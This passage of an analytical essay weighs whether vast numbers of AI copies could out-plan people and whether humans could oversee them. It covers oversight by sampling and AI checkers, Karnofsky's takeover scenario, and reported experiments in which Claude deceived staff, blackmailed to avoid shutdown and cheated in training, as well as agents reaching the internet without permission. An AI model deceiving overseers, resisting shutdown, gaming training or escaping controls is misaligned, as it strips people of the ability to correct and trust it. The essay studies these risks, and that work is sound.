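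*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) isolates the effect of search by giving one program more of it while leaving its neural network unchanged. The program scored 1,658 points when it played the network's first choice without searching ahead, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, while the next 90,000 added only 137, or about 41 points for each doubling of search.

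Better judgment helped more than the extra search. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches, while the larger one reached about 240 points more with 10,000. The comparison is not quite even, because each search takes less computing power with a smaller network.

Returns can also shrink when players lack information. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program called Obscuro against copies of itself with half the thinking time, in matches of 10,000 games:

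| Thinking time per move | Score against half the time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

A millionfold increase in thinking is about 20 doublings. If each doubling added 16 points, the total gain would be 320 points, enough to score 86% against the original program. No one has tested that range, and the gain per doubling might keep falling.

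Games make planners look more capable than they would be elsewhere, because a chess program knows the rules, can calculate exactly what a move does to the board, and can tell who has won. The ministry has only an approximate model of its gas network and of the people who use it. If the model wrongly assumes that households will turn down their heating when asked, a more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that depends on this mistake.

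A clear score does not guarantee large returns to extra effort either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train NanoGPT as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human labour would have gained about 4%. AI was better value only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model. Newer models may do better.

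### Why a better forecast may reach only a little further

The ministry's need for gas depends on the weather, which is chaotic: small errors in measuring today's conditions grow exponentially. If the error doubles at regular intervals,

forecast range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, starts at half a degree, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches eight degrees. That takes four doublings, or eight days. Better measurements extend the range as follows:

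| Precision of the measurements | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's | 8 days |
| 10 times better | 15 days |
| 1,000 times better | 28 days |
| 1 million times better | 48 days |

Each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same 6.6 days to the forecast. If the ministry reduced the error by averaging independent instruments, it would need a million times as many to become a thousand times more precise, which would add 20 days. A million planners studying the same readings would add nothing once they had the best possible weather model. Real weather is harder to predict than the weather in this example, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in whole storms.

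Planners can sometimes manage without a long forecast. A ministry that can redirect gas every morning needs to forecast only the next day or two, so revising plans quickly partly makes up for limited foresight. It can't rely on quick revisions for an import terminal that takes two months to set up.

The number of possible plans also outgrows any workforce. It doubles with each new measure, so eight billion copies examining one plan each could cover every combination of 32 measures but not of 33. If order matters too, 20 measures can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Planners don't have to examine every plan. Chess programs ignore almost all possible continuations, and a ministry can decide separately on measures that don't affect each other. But knowing what to ignore takes judgment, and a search that skips most plans may miss the best one.

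### Secrets and opponents

More thinking cannot recover information that isn't in the available evidence. If the neighbour's president has told nobody whether the gas will stop, the ministry's planners can estimate the odds, but a spy or a revealing purchase order might help more than another million planners.

Opponents can also counter extra planning. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal chances will break even on average against any opponent, even a million planners who have studied every earlier game. If both sides in a chess match double their search, neither should gain an advantage.

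An advantage in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can be lucrative but temporary. A founder of the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on one such market, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His result was exceptional among a great many traders. His co-founder expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, which would make further gains harder for everyone, including other AI systems.

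Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that even small advantages in planning can compound quickly, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who turned modest advantages into dominance. The arithmetic is consistent with this when contests are frequent, since a side with a 52% chance of winning each contest has about an 89% chance of winning most of a thousand independent ones. A small advantage matters less when everything depends on one decision. The conquistadors are weaker evidence about planning, because they also benefited from European diseases and many local allies.

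### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine can run on less fuel. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less, even if they don't know why.

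Millions of AI copies could gather much of this knowledge. The ministry could put one in every factory and update its plan each minute, so the objection that a central office would be too slow is much weaker. AI systems already do some of this work. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen describes how its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

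As with Chollet's objection, this reply is weaker for knowledge that nobody has written down. People may also have reasons to mislead a planner. If the ministry asks a hospital and a brickworks how badly they need gas, both may exaggerate. A copy can read their meters, but it can't check how much money the brickworks' owner would accept to shut for a week. A market can reveal that, because the owner will sell the gas if the price is high enough. The ministry's copies could run an auction, but they would then be relying on prices for this information, as Hayek recommended.

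Some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people have to choose. For example, householders may not know how cold a room they would tolerate until they see the heating bill.

### Forecasting tournaments

AI forecasting has improved rapidly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, still ranked professional human forecasters above AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. An AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time on 5 September. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

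ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI with superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

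The uncertainty ranges are wide, so "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human standard stays fixed. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

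Another weakness is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for questions it takes from prediction platforms. Dominus (2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters in August. At least 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had done reliably better after correction for the number of tests. An AI system could therefore come close to superforecasters on these questions largely by copying the price.

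The AI systems' main strength seems to be how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour, but describes its judgment as generally worse than a person's. Extra copies and speed can therefore already improve forecasts, and better judgment can also help greatly. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. At least some of what people fail to foresee can therefore be predicted without perfect measurements.

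Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about what will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if the government acted differently. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told the blog that AI probably still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

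Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Governments usually ration gas in bad winters, so blackouts may be more common in years with rationing even if rationing prevents many of them. A ministry that concluded from this correlation that rationing causes blackouts would abandon a useful measure.

### How long a task AI can carry out

A plan also has to work in its details, so METR's time horizons matter here too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours on its older tasks, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. On the longer tasks that METR introduced in November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes these figures from the news site The Information.

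Estimates of models' time horizons depend on the tasks and statistical method used. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR reports that a correction in March then lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always completed around a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with repeated sampling, extra copies would mainly help on the tasks with mixed results.

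Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR's original tasks were easier than real work, all of which METR had acknowledged. None of the tasks involved coordinating or competing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. The ministry's gas crisis would involve all of these difficulties.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% chance of success isn't enough for software work, and it isn't enough for planning either. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each independently has an 80% chance, the whole plan works only 11% of the time. Extra copies can catch and repair some failures, but not those that do irreversible damage.

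In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, while company experts can finish similar work much faster. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it, since forecasters had expected a difference of up to tenfold.

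OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. Some of that increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The agents did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79% of the time. They still struggled to plan experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

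## Human control over such a system

Whether people could direct and stop an AI system equal to millions of minds is a separate question from whether the system, or whoever commands it, could gain power over everyone else. For example, a perfectly obedient system could still make its owner more powerful than any government.

### Reading what the system writes

Supervisors who wanted to follow everything such a system did would have to read what it wrote. At 10^13 tokens a day, the round figure that Chan and colleagues use for OpenAI, and 240,000 tokens per reader per day,

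readers needed = 10^13 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 42 million

That is nearly five times the number of full-time researchers in the world. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that each person reads 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 380 words a minute, without ever stopping to check a claim. If the output grew 3.4-fold a year, the readers needed would outnumber the world's labour force in less than four years. Customers now read many of the answers they ask for, but AI researchers that mostly wrote to one another would have no such readers.

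A developer can read a random sample instead. Ten thousand full-time readers would cover 0.024% of the output. A fault that appears in 10,000 outputs a day has a 91% chance of turning up in that day's sample, compared with about 1 in 4,200 for a fault that appears only once. Sampling therefore finds recurring faults quickly but will probably miss a single disastrous act.

Sampling also works only if readers can spot a fault from one piece of the work, and if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being observed. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real use, its behaviour got worse.

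People can also control a system without reading its output. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that an operator can give each copy only the access its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt the system when something unusual happens, and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that people can control AI this way even if its aims do not match their own, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The attack on Hugging Face suggests that control is harder than that, because OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission. Better barriers might have stopped them, however.

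### Using AI to check AI

Another AI system could read everything and pass only the suspicious items to people. If it flagged 0.1% of the output, the developer would still need 42,000 full-time readers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If it flagged 0.01%, 4,200 readers would be enough. The checker must therefore raise very few false alarms and still catch the real problems.

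Suppose 20 million human-equivalents each finish one task a day, and 1% of the tasks, or 200,000, contain a serious mistake. Each checker misses a random 10% of the mistakes it is able to recognise. The number that get through depends on whether the checkers have the same blind spots as the workers:

| Checkers in a row | Mistakes left with no shared blind spots | Mistakes left if half fall in shared blind spots |
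|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 100,100 |

If the checkers share blind spots, even a million of them would leave 100,000 mistakes a day uncaught. Copies of the worker model are convenient checkers, but they probably share the most blind spots with it, and even models from other companies share many. Software that runs a program's tests or checks a proof line by line doesn't have this weakness, but it can only confirm what somebody thought to specify.

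A checker might also share the worker's unwanted aims. If flawed training made a model hide its mistakes, a second copy might help to hide them. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. They also warn that a system with the wrong aims could "poison" the development of its successors, so that a fault in one generation would carry over to the next.

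As AI takes over AI research, people may also get worse at checking its work, because they will have fewer chances to notice problems and will lose the expertise to fix them. A developer could keep some staff in practice by having them do research without AI, but it would have to pay them for work that AI could do faster.

### How much direction the work needs

Even if a system never made a mistake, somebody would still have to tell it what to do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the human effort this takes. A task consists of *E* decisions. For a share *ν* (nu) of them, the AI agent cannot work out what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also spend effort on each decision checking the result (*c_v*), correcting errors (*c_c*) and dividing the task into pieces the agent can handle (*c_d*):

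human effort = (*ν* + *c_v* + *c_c* + *c_d*) × *E*

A better agent needs less human effort per decision, but twice as much work still needs twice as much human effort. Liang simulated tasks of 5,000 decisions, 30% of which were new to the agent, and measured human effort in units, where one unit is the effort of specifying one new decision. An ordinary agent needed 0.84 units per decision, while a more reliable agent that corrected most of its own errors needed 0.36.

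If directing an agent takes a tenth of the effort of doing the work oneself, which Liang treats as an excellent result, 20 million AI researchers would need 2 million human supervisors. A company with 10,000 staff could direct only 100,000 of them, and the other 19.9 million would have to wait or work without direction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs. Liang's model may explain why that would happen.

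The model is less secure than its formula looks. Liang acknowledges that the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and explains how each could fail:

- Automatic tests and proofs can replace much of the checking.
- One general instruction can settle many smaller decisions.
- An agent that learned during a task would need less and less help. If the chance that it needed to ask a question at decision number *t* were 1/*t*, it would ask about 7 questions in the first thousand decisions and only about 14 in the first million.

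Liang thinks learning during a task is the most likely way for the model to fail, but that such learning would require a breakthrough in how AI systems are designed.

Greater reliability also matters more than the formula suggests. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time, a person has to check the work every 22 steps to keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or more. At 99.9% per step, a check every 223 steps is enough. Cutting errors tenfold therefore cuts the number of checks about tenfold, and human effort would fall if reliability improved faster than the amount of work grew. Liang thinks this would take a lot of engineering, because each tenfold cut in errors requires roughly as much as the one before. A company with millions of AI engineers might be able to do that much.

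If people stop giving direction, the system can keep working by making the missing decisions itself. Liang imagines giving an agent $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The owner can give this instruction in one sentence and check the result with one number. But the owner might object to an app that was barely legal or that collapsed after six months, and might not realize this until the agent proposed one. If nobody reviews the proposals, the agent decides whether such an app is acceptable.

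A company racing its rivals has a strong reason to stop reviewing the work of its AI researchers, which would otherwise spend most of their time waiting for people. People would then do much less work, but only because they had given up most of the decisions.

Switching a system off takes much less effort than directing it, but people have to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and act in time. If the copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, each can do 10 to 100 hours of human work during a one-hour emergency meeting. A company might also hesitate to switch off a system that brings in most of its income. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies make the decision easier by preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads without stopping everything else.

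### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky asks in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* what would happen if AI systems tried to overpower humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside whether they would try. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had usually imagined an AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argues that ordinary human ability would be enough if four conditions held:

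- There are enough copies to rival humanity in number.
- Each copy has the skills of a capable person who works remotely.
- The copies share an aim that conflicts with people's interests, and they act on it together.
- They can get hold of money, machines or human helpers.

The several hundred million copies in his forecast would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then rent more chips with money they earned and find ways to use each chip more efficiently, which might bring their number into the billions.

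Karnofsky accepts that AI systems would have a harder time because people own the chips and power stations and can disconnect the copies, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He expects companies to run huge numbers of copies throughout the economy because it is profitable. Copies waiting for an opportunity would mostly behave well, so nobody would have a reason to disconnect them. They might also pay or persuade people to rent servers for them, which would make those servers look like ordinary human property.

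Electricity limits how many copies could hide in this way. At 48 watts each, the figure implied by OpenAI's power use and a workforce of 20 million, a million human-equivalents would draw as much power as about 38,000 American homes, and ten thousand would draw as much as about 400. Unless software became far more efficient, a small group could therefore escape notice much more easily than one as numerous as humanity. In Karnofsky's argument, the copies that companies run openly and trust are more worrying.

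The condition about skill is not yet met, since the best models still fail at many ordinary jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater ability would bring a decisive advantage in the skills that matter most for gaining power. In their guide, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since roughly matched the accuracy of superforecasters on one test. This casts doubt on the forecasting prediction but does not refute it, because matching skilled individuals falls short of clearly beating a team of them.

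Liang argues that new scientific ideas have to be developed one after another, so a hostile system could not invent enough to get far ahead of people overnight, and there would be warning signs. But Liang adds that a system could use what people already know, including methods of cyberattack and manipulation, without any new ideas. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but he compares an AI revolt to a civil war, in which people can go from keeping quiet to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

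### Whether the copies would turn against people

Karnofsky assumes that the copies share a goal hostile to people, and the rest of his argument depends heavily on this. Copies of one model can have opposite goals if their instructions differ. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that a system with an unlimited goal would have reasons to seek resources and protect itself, but argues that high ability does not require such a goal. Whether a system has one depends on how people design it and what tasks they give it, and a system that designs a bridge and then stops has little reason to seek power.

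Amodei takes a position between this view and the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He rejects the second as a vague theoretical argument, partly because models in practice pick up many human-like motives and personalities from their training text rather than pursuing one narrow goal. But training is unpredictable, and he thinks some of the strange behaviour it produces could be persistent and destructive.

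Amodei gives three examples from Anthropic's experiments with Claude:

- After training on material that suggested Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions.
- When the researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Other companies' models often did the same.
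- After Claude cheated in training tasks despite instructions not to, it also began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling the model that cheating in those tasks was welcome, because it helped the company find flaws in them.

Critics object that such experiments push a model into bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training might contain similar traps that nobody notices until later, and that the cheating happened in tasks Anthropic actually used for training. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that millions of copies would adopt the same long-term aim and pursue it together.

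A small fraction of the copies could threaten human control by turning against people. If 0.1% of 20 million human-equivalents did so, there would be 20,000 of them, more than the staff of many large organisations. They would still have to find one another without alerting the rest.

### Whether other AI systems would defend people

AI systems' lack of bodies may not protect people for long. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine that skilled humans on another planet, as numerous as the people on Earth, tried to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. They could trade on financial markets, hire people and operate machines remotely, and we would be right to worry. Amodei adds that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. AI systems could also take control of existing robots or help to build new ones.

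Other AI systems might be a better defence. If many companies and governments have their own, one hostile system would face many equally capable opponents. Karnofsky replies that this fails if AI systems in general cooperate against people, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true, but it again assumes that the systems share an aim. If only one developer's system turned hostile, the balance between systems would matter a great deal.

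Amodei gives a more specific reason for doubt. Developers train their systems with similar methods, so the same fault could appear in many of them at once, and because training is expensive, most systems might derive from a few models. Good systems might also fail to stop bad ones where attack is easier than defence. For example, a new virus can spread by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

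Amodei's version of Karnofsky's argument needs fewer copies because each one is more capable. He thinks that 50 million geniuses working many times faster than people would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. He is uncertain whether they would choose to, and considers the danger real but not probable by default. Max Tegmark, who is more pessimistic, told CBS News that an unrestrained race to build billions of superintelligent robots would make a loss of control within a few decades much more likely than not. Neither of them bases his view on a calculation that others could check.

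### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to inferring a system's power from its ability. They argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, and that people should ask separately what a system can do and how much it can change the world. For example, a brilliant lawyer with no licence, clients or access to a court has almost no legal power.

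On this view, many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, organisations and physical equipment, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. People would therefore have many chances to intervene between a laboratory advance and its effects on society.

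This is a strong reply to the assumption that an intelligent system gains power automatically. Karnofsky's argument relies on a weaker assumption, that people will voluntarily hand over money, equipment and responsibility. A company that lets AI agents pay suppliers and manage its servers has itself removed some of the outside limits on what those agents can do.

Development and deployment are also becoming harder to tell apart. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, often for AI research, and that outsiders may not know. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, before any customer had used the system, so controls that begin when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

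### When the system obeys a few people

If training made the system do exactly what its owners wanted, it would not rebel, but its owners would become more powerful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, warns of superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people".

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. If an illegal order needs the cooperation of 1,000 officials, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 99.996%. If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only ten officials, the chance falls below 10%. Amodei describes this as too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people could operate an army of drones, or read the communications of an entire population, without persuading any soldiers or police officers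 to help.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and extensive surveillance. He worries next about democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, then AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. Companies lack a state's legal authority, but they control data centres and have daily contact with enormous numbers of users. His main recommendation is to stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. This would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

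He considers two things that might stop such a country or company from dominating the rest. Nuclear weapons might deter it, but powerful AI might find submarines that are now hidden, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never provide a clear moment to threaten retaliation. Other countries might develop defences, but he thinks they would need comparable AI to do so. Even if several powers were equally matched, each could use AI to repress its own people.

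Chan and colleagues write that courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can limit one another only as long as none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A legislature that investigates a company needs to understand the company's answers. A legislature with 200 staff may not know what to ask a company with 20 million AI researchers.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an extreme case in which a superintelligent system holds limited authority over people. Theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability. Rost tests the arrangement against six requirements, including that people can hold the authority to account and can correct it or shut it down, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the system's powers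 within limits and making government more resilient.

The other two would need new political theory. People could not follow the system's reasons for its decisions, and they would depend on its goodwill even if it never harmed them. One tradition in political philosophy holds that people are not free if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, whether or not that power is ever used.

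Rost finds that separate checks on an authority can fail together, because each depends on people's ability to understand what the authority is doing. If a court, an auditor and a newspaper each miss 10% of abuses independently, only one abuse in a thousand goes undetected. But if all three rely on the same AI model to explain the evidence, and the model misses 10% of abuses, one in ten goes undetected.

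Chan and colleagues mention that rivals may catch up quickly, which would help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate that freely downloadable models are four months behind the best private ones. But if AI research sped up tenfold at the leading company alone, a four-month lead would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### What governments could do

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance, because AI progress might soon move faster than lawmaking. They propose measures with three purposes:

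- To find out what is happening, governments could require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is improving, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. Independent auditors could work inside the companies.
- To control the pace, governments could demand adequate safety measures before development continues, limit how far abilities may rise in a given period, and develop ways to verify international agreements.
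- To protect society, governments could write emergency plans, require their own AI systems to follow the law, and give citizens and the different branches of government AI tools with which to check one another.

Auditors, like the companies, would be unable to read most of the output. A hundred auditors each reading 240,000 tokens a day would cover about two millionths of what OpenAI's systems produce. They would have to rely on summary measures, on access to the most important decisions, and on AI tools that might make the same mistakes as the system being inspected.

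California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require leading AI developers to disclose safety information, and Amodei supports both as a first step. Chan and colleagues consider current reporting rules inadequate because they either do not properly cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which measurements to report. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, and in September 2026 they announced plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to CBS News.

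Controls on AI can concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. For a similar reason, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, and would rather make society more resilient to misuse. If only three companies could run the most capable systems, inspectors would have fewer data centres to visit and terrorists would have fewer systems to exploit, but anyone who gained control of one of those companies would have only two comparable rivals.
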